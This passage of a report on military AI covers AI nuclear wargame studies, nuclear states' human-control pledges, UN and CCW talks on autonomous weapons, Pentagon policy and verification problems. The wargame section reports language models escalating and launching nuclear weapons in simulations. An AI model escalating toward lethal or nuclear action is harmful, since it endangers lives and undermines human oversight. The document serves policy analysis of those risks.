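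Touchent thinks Japanese writing about nuclear war may explain this, but the test can't confirm that. In the same data, adding one line that told the model to reason in English, the language it was already working in, raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. That finding is simpler and at least as worrying for anyone who writes instructions for military software. The game is a poor model of a real crisis because its prompt didn't mention victims and launching always won. The test also had only 30 runs for each combination of model, situation and language.

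These studies follow two from 2024 that used older models. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The 2026 studies add evidence about deadlines, repeated questions and language, but they still don't compare the decisions real officers make with and without a model's advice, so we don't know whether bad advice would change anyone's decision.

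### What nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now made some form of this commitment. India repeated its commitment in October 2026. At the same time, it offered to turn its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first into a legal agreement, but it did not offer to do the same with its statement about AI.

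The wording of these pledges matters more than their number. The American and Chinese affirmation covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so a president who decided to launch because of an AI's false warning would not have broken it. France and Britain promise human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which seems to also cover warning and advice. But their pledge doesn't specify whether an officer who only passes on the software's assessment is exercising human control.

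The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons, but it expired without passing.

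Austria, Mexico and four other countries were the original sponsors of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or Resolution 80/23. The resolution, which is not legally binding, "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves.

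The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it; the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text left out the possible benefits of AI in NC3. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks outside NC3. So most of these governments accept human control of the launch decision but don't want the Assembly to set rules for everything that leads up to it.

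Talks had produced no binding agreement by late 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states spent most of the first UN discussion devoted to military AI, held in Geneva in June, on conventional weapons, although many speakers said that humans must make nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference had ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda again for the session that began in September.

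Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a warning centre's software learned from data or follows fixed rules. Governments also don't want to show rivals how their warning systems work.

### What the five expectations imply

If human and machine judgement do combine into something better, the benefit in nuclear command will come from officers who can check the software independently. An officer who can look at raw radar data and knows how an enemy would probably attack may catch errors the software misses. One who sees only the software's summary adds almost nothing, because the summary contains the same errors. As with air-defence crews, armed forces could plant false alarms to test whether officers catch errors, but they could never test them against a real attack.

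In a partnership led by a human, the leader must do more than sign off on a decision. The leader needs to know the confidence level of each source, which sources could share a fault, and what would happen if the country waited. Software that drafts options could help if its designers ensure that the options always include waiting and asking for more information. The greatest risk is the shortage of time, because a leader with six minutes to decide will probably choose from whatever options are presented.

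A small team could use AI to watch far more sensors than it could alone. The usual danger in supervising several machines is that they need attention at the same time, but here their alarms may also seem to confirm each other. Ten alarms from ten sensors would look like overwhelming evidence, even if one faulty update had caused them all. Supervisors would therefore need a display showing which sensors share software and data, which is more useful than a count of alarms.

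Machines could direct people in nuclear forces without much change to anyone's job. Missile crews already train to check that an order is genuine and then carry it out, and they have no way to judge whether it is wise. This works as long as a person with better information gave the order. If software produced the warning, ranked the options and prepared the message, and a hurried leader approved it, the crew turning their keys would be the last human action in a process that machines had largely determined. Nuclear forces would then fit Sparrow and Henschke's idea of the minotaur quite well, although the leader could still refuse.

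People would most obviously lose control if retaliation were automated, but they could also lose it with a president in full command, if every source repeated the same error and nobody had time to find it. A conventional flash war could add to the danger by convincing leaders that an attack was likely just before a false alarm arrived. A mistaken nuclear launch would also be harder to correct than a drone's mistake, after which commanders can change its instructions, because the government might not survive long enough.

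## What do governments require of the human in control?

No treaty specifies how much a person must know or do before an autonomous weapon attacks. The United States tells its armed forces to design weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many other governments, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want a binding rule that requires more human involvement, often described as "meaningful human control". In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a text without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

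### What the law of armed conflict already demands

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution also apply to attacks with autonomous weapons, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. But the commander has to meet them before launch, without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit.

This is hardest for proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Suppose a drone will attack one of ten enemy trucks and is equally likely to choose any of them. Nine are on an empty road, where a strike would kill no civilians, and the tenth is parked beside a market, where a strike would probably kill eight. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.8. A commander might accept that average for an enemy truck, even though they would never approve a strike on the tenth truck, the one attack that the rule is meant to prevent. The commander can exclude the market from the search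 area, but only if someone knows that the truck is there.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. They have a point, since a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded town is probably breaking the law already. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, said other governments want new rules to close gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. For example, war-crimes law mostly punishes people who meant to do wrong or knew the risk. A commander who honestly relied on a misleading test report might escape conviction, although the state would still be responsible.

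The ICRC wants a treaty to do more than restate existing law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine such weapons being used in realistic combat without seriously endangering civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

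The same paper would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while enemy forces are using them or there is some other military reason to attack them. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, and software that recognises the bus may not detect the change. These two rules would make autonomous weapons less useful to an army, which could not use them against infantry or against civilian lorries that the enemy had taken over.

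### Two standards, clause by clause

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a law. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations abroad. The directive's central clause requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon again left "appropriate levels" undefined when it revised the policy in 2023. CNAS (2023) reports that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

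For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Most of these weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming objects, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

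No single agreed text defines meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of such control. The ICRC thinks human control is meaningful only if engineers have tested the weapon in realistic and varied conditions and found it adequately predictable and reliable. The table compares the Directive with the demands of these two organisations.

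| | Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels" of judgment | Enough control to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack |
| Understanding | Operators trained in the system's abilities and limits | Users who understand how it functions, and a system whose behaviour they can predict, explain and trace |
| Targets | No type of lawful target ruled out | No people, and only objects that are military by nature |
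| Time and area | As the commander intends; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | Whatever limits keep the effects lawful and predictable |
| Exceptions | Some weapons skip senior review, and officials can waive it | None to the ban on targeting people |
| Force | Internal policy of one department | A binding treaty, if states agree to one |

The two standards are more alike than their slogans. The Directive also requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The standards differ most on which targets are acceptable and who can make exceptions.

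### One drone under both standards

Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over a district for 30 minutes and attack any truck of a model that the enemy uses to carry soldiers. Local farmers drive the same model. The operator can recall the drone while the link works but doesn't see its target before it attacks.

The drone could satisfy the Directive. A commander chose the district, the duration and the type of target, and these choices involve judgement about the use of force. If the drone passed its tests, the operators were properly trained and lawyers found the weapon lawful, the three officials could decide that this level of judgement was appropriate. Under the Directive, a model of vehicle is too general to count as a target an operator has selected, so the drone would need the senior review. But the Directive does not require the operator to know which truck the drone will hit.

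The same drone would fail the ICRC's standard. The trucks are military targets only because of how the enemy uses them, and the software can't tell whether a truck is carrying soldiers or vegetables. The operator has the time and means to recall the drone but lacks the information to know when to do so.

The army could satisfy both standards by reprogramming the drone to look only for air-defence radars on an empty ridge. The ICRC accepts some autonomous attacks on objects like these, whose military character is unlikely to change during the flight.

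Diplomats also disagree about when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked states in 2025 whether control could be indirect in some cases, such as when people exercise it before the weapon chooses its target. If so, the truck-hunting drone would more plausibly meet both standards. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the experts that their text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase. That seems reasonable for a missile in its last seconds of flight, but less so for a drone that circles for half an hour, because the situation below can change completely in that time.

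A drone with no antenna, like those Ukrainian investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, might not comply even with the American rules. The Directive incorporates a Pentagon principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways, but such a drone could not receive a command.

### Did the United States change its rules in 2026?

The Directive's definitions were apparently still in force in July 2026, when Just Security published an argument for updating them. In June, President Trump had issued a memorandum ordering security agencies to adopt AI faster. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI systems and requires the defence secretary to issue a policy update. It is unclear whether that update has altered Directive 3000.09.

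The Pentagon has changed its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by NDTV, says officials approved the new version in April without announcing it. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing those in which a human initiates them. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

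The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the word "critical" lets officials decide which decisions need a human. The Pentagon is also creating a command for autonomous weapons. In December, Vincent (2026) reported on the plans in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months before the memo.

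Some American allies are considering a similar move. British defence officials were weighing whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and other NATO countries were debating whether to relax similar limits, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor summarised in June. One British official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This is the competition argument again, and it is weaker for a planned strike than for a drone whose link an enemy can jam.

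### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI can also set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he didn't rule them out later. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. Its officials said they had no plans for either use, but objected to a contractor deciding how the armed forces could use what they had bought.

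The Pentagon's position has a democratic justification, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Commanders also need to know that a supplier won't object in the middle of a war. But a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled out fully autonomous weapons, since the Directive permits them after review. Anthropic's rule was clearer, and it reflected the company's knowledge of how its own models fail.

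However, that rule applied only to Anthropic, and the Pentagon responded by replacing the company's models. A company can keep its own product out of a weapon, but this doesn't ensure that a person stays in control if the customer can buy from another supplier.

### What the public accepts

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a January 2026 survey in which 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

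| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Advises during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

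In every country, people were more accepting of the non-lethal uses and least accepting of the system that destroys enemy units by itself, but average support for that system fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) Britain, whose government is one of those considering looser rules, therefore has the most sceptical public in the survey.

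People's general view of AI best predicted their support for its military use. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a scale of belief in AI's benefits. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous lethal use. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may fear what rivals would do with AI, but the researchers can't test this with the survey data.

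The survey question described the autonomous system as a defence system, which probably made it more acceptable. Respondents also weren't told how carefully anyone would check the AI's suggested attacks, so the survey can't show whether people would accept an officer who approves each suggestion in five seconds. If the public demands only that a human be present, an army could meet that demand with hurried approvals.

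### The Geneva talks

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, a group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) calls this a significant breakthrough. The elements cover systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

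That definition leaves a large gap. It seems to exclude software that proposes targets if an officer has to approve each one, even if the officer has no time to check anything, because the system can't attack without human intervention. It probably would not have covered the strike on the school at Minab, as officials have described it.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. But the experts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to the design and development of weapons, and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but doesn't specify which state asked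 for which cut.

Some of these cuts are odd for the United States, because the Pentagon's Directive requires reliable, traceable and explainable technology and covers design and development. If the United States asked for those cuts, it may have objected less to the requirements than to other countries holding it to them. Turkey was more explicit, telling the experts that the words "control" and "human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing law.

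CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, had also called for measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Human Rights Watch doesn't mention that clause among the cuts. Stop Killer Robots considers automation bias a threat to meaningful human control, and the evidence on how people use machine advice supports the concern. But states could not tell from the draft wording whether they had done enough. A rule requiring exercises with planted errors would be easier to apply.

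The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour, and during the conference campaigners said more than 95 backed a treaty. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

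The CCW works by consensus, however, so a few states can block what most others want. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

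Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Treaty supporters could also negotiate in the General Assembly or among themselves, where no single state could stop them. That would probably produce a stronger text, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not sign it.

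### Could anyone check?

A single software setting may be the only difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't. Suppose an army owns 1,000 identical drones and has loaded forbidden software onto 100 of them. Inspectors who examine 50 at random have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But if loading the software takes five minutes, the army can remove it before the visit and reload it afterwards, and the inspectors would find nothing even if they examined all 1,000 drones.

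Inspectors could check each drone's software against a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the approved program. Any change to the program would change the code. A match would show that the drone carried the approved program on the day of the inspection, but the drone could still run different software in battle. Someone would also have to read the program before approving it, and few armies would let a rival do that, because the rival could learn how to fool their drones.

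Even within one country, frequent updates make weapons difficult to review. The US Department of Defense requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings become substantially different from what officials approved. Because the weapon is compared with the approved version and not the latest update, many small changes should eventually trigger a review. But someone has to keep track of the changes and decide when they add up to a substantial difference. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when other officials ask it to.

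It may not even be clear what to inspect. In a network, different sensors might find targets on different days, while separate software chooses the weapon. An inspector who examined only the drone could miss the program that picks its targets. EJIL:Talk! points out that, under the experts' definition, the combination that counts as the autonomous weapon can change with the circumstances and may be impossible to specify in advance.

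Simple rules would be easier to check than a standard such as "appropriate". If investigators recover a drone's software, they may be able to tell whether its list of targets includes people, though encryption could stop them. If a weapon's wreckage has no antenna or other receiver, they would know it broke any rule that people must be able to recall it.

For weapons that people supervise, armed forces could keep tamper-resistant records at the control station, showing what the software recommended, what the operator saw and when the operator approved the attack. These records would reveal approvals made in five seconds, but they couldn't show that an operator who took five minutes understood the target. A government could also refuse to release them after a mistaken strike.
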